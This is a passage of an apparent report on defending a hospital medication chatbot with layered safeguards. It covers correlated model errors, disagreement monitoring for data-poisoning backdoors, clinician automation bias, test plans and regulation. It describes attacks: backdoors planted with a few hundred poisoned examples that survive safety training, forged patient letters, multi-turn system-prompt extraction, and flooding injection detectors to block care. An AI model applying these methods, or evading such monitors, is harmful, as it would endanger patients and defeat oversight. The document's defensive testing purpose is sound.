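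The most useful medical measurement comes from Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. They tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, and also combined models into four groups of three that decided by majority vote. On average, all three models in a group chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of the questions, and on 6.5% when they all read the same retrieved documents.

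Those rates are far higher than independent errors would produce. On average, the 34 models answered 26.5% of the questions incorrectly. If three such models failed independently and picked at random among three wrong options, they would all give the same wrong answer to about 0.2% of questions (0.265<sup>3</sup> ÷ 9). Models trained differently can still make the same mistake, because a hard question with one tempting wrong answer can mislead them all.

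The next table gives counts for two of the groups, calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | Documents | Questions the vote got wrong (of 200) | All three gave the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Gemma 4 31B, Mistral Small 3.2 | None | 27 | 9 |
| Qwen3-32B, Gemma 4 31B, Mistral Small 3.2 | Same retrieved documents | 28 | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek-R1 | None | 29 | 14 |
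| Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek-R1 | Same retrieved documents | 26 | 18 |

The models in each of these groups come from three different companies. In the second group, retrieval slightly reduced errors but made more of them unanimous. Software that looked for disagreement would have missed 18 of the 26 errors. The counts are small. The retrieved documents were genuine, and a poisoned one would probably make the models agree more, but this experiment didn't test that.

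Confidence was little help in spotting harmful errors either. Wind and colleagues measured it by how stable the answer was when they repeated a question. Without documents, average confidence was 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for wrong answers that could cause serious harm, so a layer that withholds uncertain answers would let many of the dangerous ones through. Voting didn't solve the problem, since the groups didn't consistently beat their best member.

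Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied how much the choice of models matters. They compared 38 models on ten general benchmarks. For each pair, they took the occasions when at least one model was wrong and calculated the share *O* in which both gave the same wrong answer. They then estimated the share *E* expected by chance, allowing for each model's error rate and for how tempting each question's wrong answers were. Their corrected score is

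*κ* = (*O* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

If two models give the same wrong answer on 30% of these occasions and the rate expected by chance is 20%, *κ* is 0.125. A *κ* of zero means no more overlap than expected by chance.

To measure how different two models are, Tieman and Markou used file compression. Two texts with similar patterns take up less space when a program compresses them together. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed size of text *x*, and *xy* is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

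[*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

If two texts compress to 100 units each and to 160 together, the distance between them is 0.6. The researchers corrected this distance for character frequency, so that the remaining difference reflects the order of the characters.

The average *κ* was 0.167 for the most similar pairs of models and 0.086 for the most different, so choosing different models can roughly halve the excess overlap but doesn't remove it. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers did not predict *κ*, which was 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least similar, so a hospital can't judge independence by seeing that a few answers look different.

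*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models share a developer or architecture, and when the models are more accurate. Upgrading both the assistant and its guard should therefore reduce total errors, but the two may share a larger proportion of those that remain.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a legal benchmark, shows how shared errors can limit the benefit of combining models. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. When models failed on the same question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

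*LiveMedBench* (2026) gives a more hopeful medical result. It compared the 100 worst cases of each model and found an average overlap score of 0.24, where 1 would mean identical lists. At that score, two models share about 39 of their 100 worst cases, so most of one model's worst cases are not among the other's. The overlap is still higher than chance, which would give only ten shared cases in a set of 1,000.

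The models still made similar kinds of errors. Depending on the model, 35% to 48% of errors were failures to account for the patient's circumstances. An assistant and a guard might therefore fail on different patients but both tend to overlook a pregnancy or a kidney problem.

Fixed rules are worth putting beside a second model because a rule, such as one that blocks trimethoprim for anyone taking methotrexate, doesn't depend on what either model learned. But if the methotrexate isn't on the patient's medication list, the rule and both models may all fail to catch the interaction.

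### Monitoring disagreement between models

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues write that differences between models may also reveal data poisoning. Their 2026 paper in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, draws on 41 security studies and sets out eight hypothetical attacks on health systems.

In the experiments that Abtahi and colleagues reviewed, 100 to 500 poisoned training examples were typically enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Success rates were usually at least 60%. Abtahi and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters, not their share of the data. Yang, Jin and colleagues found that the share mattered in their fine-tuning experiments, but they were changing a model's advice to patients in general,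 not planting a response to a trigger. Many of the backdoor experiments used standard non-medical data.

Abtahi and colleagues propose to detect backdoors with MEDLEY, a framework for running several models side by side:

1. Models from different vendors, and older versions of the same model, process each case.
2. The software keeps every answer, including minority views, instead of combining them into one verdict.
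3. The hospital records how often the models disagree in normal use.
4. Staff investigate if disagreement rises suddenly, or if it concentrates in one group of patients or one type of decision.

If one vendor's model disagrees with all the others, MEDLEY treats that model as suspect. If all the current models agree with each other but differ from older versions, it treats the change as a probable advance in medicine.

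The proposal is better suited to some attacks than others. The studies of shared errors mostly concern errors that no attacker caused, which models can learn from the same public text. A secret trigger planted in one vendor's model would not be expected in another's, so the two models should disagree when the trigger appears in an input. Abtahi and colleagues argue on these grounds that models with different designs and data are unlikely to share identical vulnerabilities.

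That argument fails if the models have a common origin. In one of the paper's scenarios, an attacker poisons a vendor's base model, and 50 to 200 institutions inherit the backdoor in their fine-tuned versions. Two products with different names could then give the same wrong answer. MEDLEY's second rule has a similar gap. If someone poisons a guideline that every current model retrieves, the models' answers will match each other and differ from their past answers, which MEDLEY would classify as medical progress.

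Detection could also be slow. Suppose the medication assistant receives 1,000 questions a day and two models disagree on 4% of them, or about 1,200 a month. A backdoor that affects one question in 10,000 would add three disagreements a month, too few to notice in the total. If all three came from a group of patients who together ask 100 questions a month, disagreements in that group would rise from about four to about seven, but chance would produce a count that high in about one month in nine. After six months the count would be about 42 instead of 24, which would be a clear signal, but by then about 18 patients would have received affected answers.

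The monitoring could work faster if staff reviewed every disagreement, but that would mean 40 reviews a day. Abtahi and colleagues call MEDLEY a concept that needs testing before clinical use, and they have not measured its computing requirements, alert volume or false-positive rate. They also recommend fixed clinical constraints, such as flagging any drug combination the patient shouldn't take. These constraints would work even if every model shared the backdoor.

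### The nurse as a layer

A nurse who reviews the assistant's drafts brings knowledge that did not come from any model in the system. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which physicians' errors differed more from the models' errors than the models' errors differed from each other. But the nurse reads the draft before she decides, so automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output and discount evidence against it, can make her errors more likely to match the model's.

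The clearest estimate comes from a mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The figures show that experience isn't enough protection against wrong suggestions, but they don't predict performance in a clinic, because real products may have lower error rates than this simulated one.

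Training and explanations haven't stopped wrong AI advice from making clinicians less accurate. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which physicians lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy when an LLM gave them wrong recommendations, despite 20 hours of training in AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports another study in which visual explanations didn't remove the harm from biased AI advice. Labelling a draft as machine-written may not help much. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which bad advice made clinicians less accurate whether or not it was presented as coming from an AI.

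*Black Box Warning*, a review of LLMs in infectious disease, cites a study closer to the medication assistant's work. In that study, wrong alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall.

Other studies found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the errors larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%).

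The 0.6% rate is low partly because the model was good, with errors in only 120 observations. In the trial, 12 observations counted as harm from adopting a wrong AI answer, about one in ten of the model's errors. An attacker can make the model wrong in the cases that matter to them, so the one-in-ten figure is more relevant to security than the 0.6%.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot in real clinics. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. This suggests that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot's text wholesale, but the analysis doesn't show how they would respond to dangerous advice.

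The other layers can make the nurse less careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in aviation and monitoring tasks, people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag. A green tick marked "all checks passed" could have the same effect on a nurse with 50 drafts to read. It would be better to show her what the checks couldn't cover, for example that the interaction rule used a medication list last updated in March.

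Whether the clinician or the model answers first also matters. In one trial cited by Amoei and colleagues, the model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of 58 sampled cases when it answered second, but in 3% when it answered first. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the model's, and that a second clinician settle any disagreement. These steps would make each review longer, so the hospital might reserve them for new prescriptions and dose changes.

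They also propose measuring how much the two sets of errors overlap before a hospital adopts a tool. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong in 95, the model in 75 and both in 15. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven. A clinician who kept her own judgement could catch 60 of the model's 75 errors, instead of the 68 expected if the errors were independent. The framework is still conceptual, and reliable estimates need large samples. At these error rates, a clinician and model with independent errors would pass the suggested test in only 60% of audits, even with 20,000 cases in each audit.

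### Making guardrails block legitimate care

An attacker who can't make the assistant give dangerous advice may still stop it from helping. An injection detector withholds documents that look hostile, so someone who can add text to a patient's record could make her genuine letters look like attacks. The assistant might then lose access to her allergy list or refuse to answer. Sensitive detectors are especially vulnerable, since one like Sentinel already flags much ordinary material as an attack.

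The damage grows if the text reaches many records at once, for example through a template that an outside laboratory uses for all its reports. If the hospital receives 200 such reports a day and a nurse spends four minutes on each alert, the reviews would take more than 13 hours a day, and genuine warnings would wait in the same queue.

Other safeguards have similar weaknesses. Some services lock out a user after several suspicious messages, so someone with the patient's password could get her locked out. A corrupted drug database could make the claim check reject correct advice. These examples are based on how the safeguards work, not on measured attack rates. Hossain and colleagues argue more broadly that weak isolation between an agent's components lets a problem in one spread to the others.

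The hospital can limit how much any single alarm stops. The software should withhold only the suspicious passage of a patient's record and keep her confirmed medicines and allergies available from a separate store. If a laboratory's reports suddenly start triggering the detector, staff should get one alert instead of 200. A locked-out patient should still see the phone numbers for urgent help and for a pharmacist who can answer her question.

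## How is a layered system tested, monitored and regulated?

Layers may each pass their own tests but still obstruct each other or miss the same attack. A hospital therefore needs to test the medication assistant as a whole and with single layers switched off, and to repeat the tests when any part changes.

### A test plan

Testers work on a copy of the system with invented patients, so that no draft can reach a real patient. Suppose the copy has three added layers: a cleaner that removes commands from retrieved documents, the clinical rules, and a judge model. The testers run eight versions: one with no added layers, three with a single layer each, three with one layer removed, and one with all three layers. With six layers, the same plan needs 14 versions out of 64 possible combinations.

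Removing a layer from the full system measures what only that layer catches. This is a better guide to whether the layer is worth keeping than running it alone, which measures everything it can catch.

The first set of tests covers accidental errors. It contains ordinary questions, some with realistic faults in the patient's record, such as a letter filed under the wrong patient or a pregnancy mentioned only in a midwife's note. Many of the records should have no faults, so that testers can count how often a layer blocks a sound answer.

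The next set contains known attacks by every route, including forged letters that make a false claim without giving a command. Each attack needs a harmless counterpart, such as a letter in the same style with the correct dose. Otherwise, a layer could score well by rejecting every letter of that kind.

Finally, skilled testers try to defeat the system, adapting their approach as they go. They should see which layer stopped each attempt and hold whole conversations instead of sending single messages. Goh and colleagues cite a study of ten models in which an attack over several turns raised the average success rate for extracting the system prompt from 17.7% to 86.2%.

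The hospital needs a different group of testers for each version, and each group needs the same amount of time. Replaying attacks that worked on the full system isn't enough, because the testers designed those attacks to beat that system's defences. Hiring new testers for every version is expensive, so a hospital might reserve adaptive testing for the full system and the versions with one layer missing. The testers should also make each check time out, to confirm that the system fails open or closed as its designers intended.

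### What to measure

An overall attack success rate can be low even when one type of attack always succeeds. Suppose a system stops all 475 test attacks that use stock commands but none of the 25 that use forged letters. The overall success rate is only 5%. Testers should report the rate for each type of attack separately.

Tests should use severe clinical harm as the main measure, because ASR and CHER can move in opposite directions, as they did for one model in MPIB. Physicians should check at least a sample of the judge's verdicts, and testers should report unusable verdicts separately.

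Wrongful blocks should be broken down by patient group and language. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends in draft guidance that makers of AI devices analyse performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity and clinical site, among other factors. Its list doesn't mention language, which matters a great deal for a chatbot because a detector trained mostly on English could flag an ordinary letter in Polish or miss a malicious command in one.

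Testers can have human translators put the same questions into each language the hospital serves. They need enough questions to distinguish a real difference between languages from chance. If the system wrongly blocks 2% of questions in English and 6% in Polish, a test with 50 questions in each language would show about one wrong block in English and three in Polish, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 questions in each, it would show about 20 and 60.

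The testers should also count how many patients whose questions are blocked get a suitable next step, such as a crisis line or a nurse's reply within a set time. They should report the delay for the slowest 1% of answers as well as the typical delay, because the answer to an urgent question may be among the slowest.

To measure how often two layers miss the same attack, testers have to run every layer on every case, even if an earlier layer has already stopped it. They can then compare the share of attacks that both layers miss with the share expected if the layers failed independently.

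### Reading the results

The figures below are invented. The adaptive column shows how many of each version's 20 testers caused at least one severely harmful answer.

| Version | Severe harm, 2,000 ordinary questions | Severe harm, 500 known attacks | Adaptive testers who succeeded | Wrongful blocks, 1,000 legitimate questions | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added layers | 30 | 200 | Not run | 5 | 4 s |
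| Cleaner only | 40 | 90 | Not run | 8 | 5 s |
| Rules only | 9 | 70 | Not run | 12 | 4 s |
| Judge only | 12 | 80 | Not run | 45 | 8 s |
| All but the cleaner | 4 | 45 | 14 | 50 | 8 s |
| All but the rules | 26 | 60 | 18 | 47 | 9 s |
| All but the judge | 15 | 30 | 16 | 15 | 5 s |
| All three | 14 | 28 | 9 | 52 | 9 s |

Used alone against known attacks, the judge cuts cases of severe harm from 200 to 80. Removing it from the full system adds only two cases and avoids 37 wrongful blocks, so a hospital with only these results might drop it. In the adaptive tests, however, 16 of 20 testers succeeded without the judge and 9 of 20 succeeded with it. The known attacks were probably too similar to the ones the rules already stop. With so few testers, the hospital would want to repeat the adaptive test before relying on that difference.

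The cleaner has a more serious problem, because it adds ten severe harms in 2,000 ordinary questions, probably by deleting clinical facts. It prevents 17 severe harms in 500 attacks, but if one question in 10,000 comes with an attack, it causes about 50 severe harms per 10,000 questions and prevents about 0.03. The hospital should repair it before launch, for example by making it keep every drug, dose and symptom.

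Every version answers the same fixed cases, so the testers can compare the versions case by case. Suppose removing a layer adds a net eight harmful answers. If nine cases got worse and one got better, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. If 14 got worse and six got better, it would do so about 12% of the time, so the same difference of eight is much weaker evidence that the layer helps.

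A test that finds no severe harms also needs a large sample to show that they are rare. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, testers need about 3,000 cases with no severe harm.

### Who checks what, before and after release

Goh and colleagues set out security checks for the whole life of a hospital LLM. Their October 2026 article is a Viewpoint, which argues for a framework and is not a systematic review of the evidence.

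| Stage | Check | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Document where the training data and base model came from | Developer or vendor |
| Before release | Verify those documents and test for backdoors | Hospital IT security |
| Before release | Test clinical reasoning, bias and the handling of unsafe requests | Clinical governance committee |
| Before release | Limit the system to a clearly defined task | Committee and IT security |
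| In use | Screen inputs and filter outputs | Developer or vendor |
| In use | Control logins and request rates, and log everything the system blocks | Hospital IT security |
| In use | Approve high-impact actions | Clinicians |
| In use | Review safety events and repeat adversarial tests | IT security and committee |

When a model passes the earlier checks but fails a late one, Goh and colleagues recommend escalating the case instead of simply rejecting the model, because the failure may indicate a sophisticated attack. They also warn that ordinary safety training may not remove a backdoor, citing Anthropic research in which backdoors survived all three main safety training methods. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model therefore can't assume that the result is free of backdoors.

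They argue that a poisoned model's flawed logic is more likely to show in realistic, multi-step cases than in exam questions. That is plausible if the poisoning introduced false medical claims, but less so if it introduced a backdoor, which stays hidden in any test that lacks its trigger. The hospital therefore needs the separate backdoor tests as well.

The checklist doesn't specify how often to repeat the tests or what counts as a pass. It also treats each safeguard separately, so a hospital could complete every item without discovering that its input-cleaning step deletes symptoms.

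### What changes after release

The medication assistant can change even if nobody at the hospital has touched it. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices notes that a change may come from the developer of the underlying model rather than the device's manufacturer. If the judge runs on a rented model, an update to that model could make the judge more lenient overnight while every other layer stays the same.

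The hospital's contract should lock the version of each model and require notice before it changes. The Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) advises investors to ask whether a provider can discontinue a model and whether the company has a workable fallback, and a hospital buying the product has the same reasons to ask.

Running the same test cases every night can reveal unannounced changes. If the judge normally blocks 10 of 200 cases and one night blocks 22, staff can compare the stored verdicts to find which ones changed. The hospital should replace some of the cases every month and keep them all private, since a vendor could otherwise tune its model to them.

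New documents in the guideline library can change the advice without any change to the software. Before a document goes live, the software can rerun the test questions about every drug the document names. A pharmacist then reviews only the answers that changed.

The nurse's performance can also change. Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings after many false ones. If she sees 40 alerts a day and one in 200 is genuine, she sees a genuine one about every five days. The hospital can measure her attention by adding drafts with known mistakes to her queue, provided she knows about the tests and the software prevents the drafts from reaching patients. If the share she catches falls from 90% to 60%, the remedy is to send her fewer false alerts, since telling her to concentrate harder is unlikely to help for long.

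### Logs and privacy

Investigators need detailed logs, but these contain some of the hospital's most sensitive data. The blocked requests that Goh and colleagues want logged will include messages about overdoses and self-harm. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review of healthcare applications, concludes that leaks of patient data depend less on the model's internals than on how the system connects to clinical work. The weak points it lists include retrieval pipelines and outside services whose workings are mostly hidden. Storing logs on a vendor's server adds another such connection.

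The hospital can add each layer's verdict to the small long-term record it uses to trace affected patients, with coded numbers in place of names. A separate encrypted store holds the full text for perhaps 60 days, or longer if an investigation is open, and two named staff members must act together to read it. If an attack is discovered after the full text is deleted, investigators will have only the small record, which may not be enough to reconstruct it.

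An LLM that staff use to summarise logs could still follow instructions planted in the logged attack text, so it should have no access to patients' records and no ability to take actions.

### When to retest, roll back or go manual

The hospital should decide before launch how it will respond to incidents, because staff handling one may be reluctant to switch off a service that patients use.

| Event | What to retest | Service in the meantime |
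|---|---|---|
| Planned update to a model, prompt or rule | The full plan, on the copy | Stays on the old version |
| Nightly results move outside their normal range | The layer that changed, then the whole system | Returns to the last tested versions |
| New guideline pages | Questions about the drugs they name | Uses the old pages |
| Researchers publish a new type of attack | That attack, with adaptive testers | Continues, unless the attack works |
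| A severe error reaches a patient | The layers that should have stopped it | Nurses take over drug advice |
| The vendor withdraws the last tested version | The full plan, on its replacement | Nurses take over drug advice |

A rollback should restore all components to versions that were tested together, because an old judge with a new main model is an untested combination. A rollback won't fix a failure caused by a false guideline page, because the old version would read the same page.

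The manual process needs its own plan. Answering 1,000 questions a day at four minutes each would take about 67 hours of nursing time, or nine nurses on 7.5-hour shifts. Few hospitals can spare that many, so nurses could answer questions about high-risk drugs first and direct the rest to a pharmacist's phone line. Staff should practise switching to the manual process before they need it.

### What the law requires

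Neither US nor EU law prescribes a particular set of layers for a clinical LLM. This was the position in early October 2026:

| Rule | Status | Adversarial testing | Layered controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Binding for "cyber devices" | Not by name | Not by name |
| FDA premarket cybersecurity guidance | Final, not binding | Recommends penetration testing | Recommends several kinds of control |
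| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft, not binding | Recommends fuzz and penetration testing | Suggests controls for each threat |
| US HIPAA Security Rule | Binding | No | Several kinds of safeguard, but no layered AI checks |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but high-risk duties start later | Not by name, though it requires measures against attacks | Backup systems are optional |

**US device rules.** Section 524B, which Congress added in 2022, requires the maker of a cyber device to show reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. A cyber device is, broadly, one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. FDA's current advice on meeting the requirement is *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which replaced the June 2025 edition in February. Bloomberg Government's *FDA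 Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes that FDA's recommendations are not binding.

FDA's guidance on AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft marked "Not for implementation". Finalising it is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). At a minimum, FDA wants makers to do fuzz testing, which feeds malformed input to the software, and penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. It also suggests adversarial training against manipulated inputs and asks makers to explain how they manage any loss of accuracy.

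An assistant could pass a fuzz test and still be unsafe. Fuzz tests use malformed input, but a forged letter is well formed, so they wouldn't reveal whether such a letter can make the model recommend daily methotrexate. A penetration test might, but only if the testers attack the clinical advice as well as the network.

According to the draft, FDA generally doesn't require a plan for monitoring after release in a 510(k) submission, the route for devices similar to one already on the market, but may require one for a new type of device or a device that needs full premarket approval. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes final guidance that lets a maker agree certain changes with FDA in advance, so that each one doesn't need a new application. The plan for these changes could specify the tests that all the layers must pass together after an update.

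FDA (2026) issued its discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices on 18 August. The paper isn't guidance, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA paper explores testing a device with benchmarks and then confirming its performance in clinical conditions. One option is shadow deployment, in which the system processes real cases but its answers don't affect care. That would suit the medication assistant, because nurses could compare its drafts with their own replies. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the paper doesn't specify how much scrutiny each level of risk would bring.

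**Chatbots outside the device rules.** A chatbot that only books appointments or handles bills is not a medical device in US law, and neither is a low-risk one that only encourages healthy habits. The law also exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, but only if it advises health professionals who can check the basis for its recommendations. The medication assistant answers patients directly about their own drugs, so it doesn't fit this exemption and may well count as a device. FDA can still choose not to enforce the rules for low-risk functions, and its January 2026 guidance on decision support explains when it may do so. The Legal 500 warns that a new feature or a single marketing claim can change a product's status. Covington notes that the August discussion paper doesn't settle the question for generative AI.

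The Security Rule under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to analyse risks to electronic patient data, control access to it, record system activity and evaluate their security periodically. The rule applies whether or not the software is a medical device, but it generally doesn't cover a consumer chatbot that a patient uses on her own. It doesn't mention attacks on AI models or regulate the quality of medical advice.

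A January 2025 proposal would go further by requiring a penetration test at least once a year. Clark Hill, another law firm, explains that it would also end the distinction between "required" and "addressable" measures. Organisations can currently replace an addressable measure with an alternative if they document why. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that the government has moved the projected date for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027, and that this date could also change. According to Paubox, an email security company, opponents want the proposal withdrawn and cite the government's own estimate of about $9 billion in first-year costs. The existing rule remains enforceable in the meantime.

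Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to covering both kinds of safeguard. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust against errors and faults, and resilient against attempts to manipulate them. Where appropriate, their makers must include measures against data poisoning, tampered models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Makers may use backup or fail-safe plans to provide robustness, but the article doesn't require them. It also doesn't prescribe adversarial testing, which the Act explicitly requires only from developers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

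These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as triage of emergency patients. The August 2028 date applies to AI in products that need outside assessment under EU safety law, which includes most medical software that informs treatment. The medication assistant would probably fall under the August 2028 date, but adding an emergency triage function could make the December 2027 date apply.
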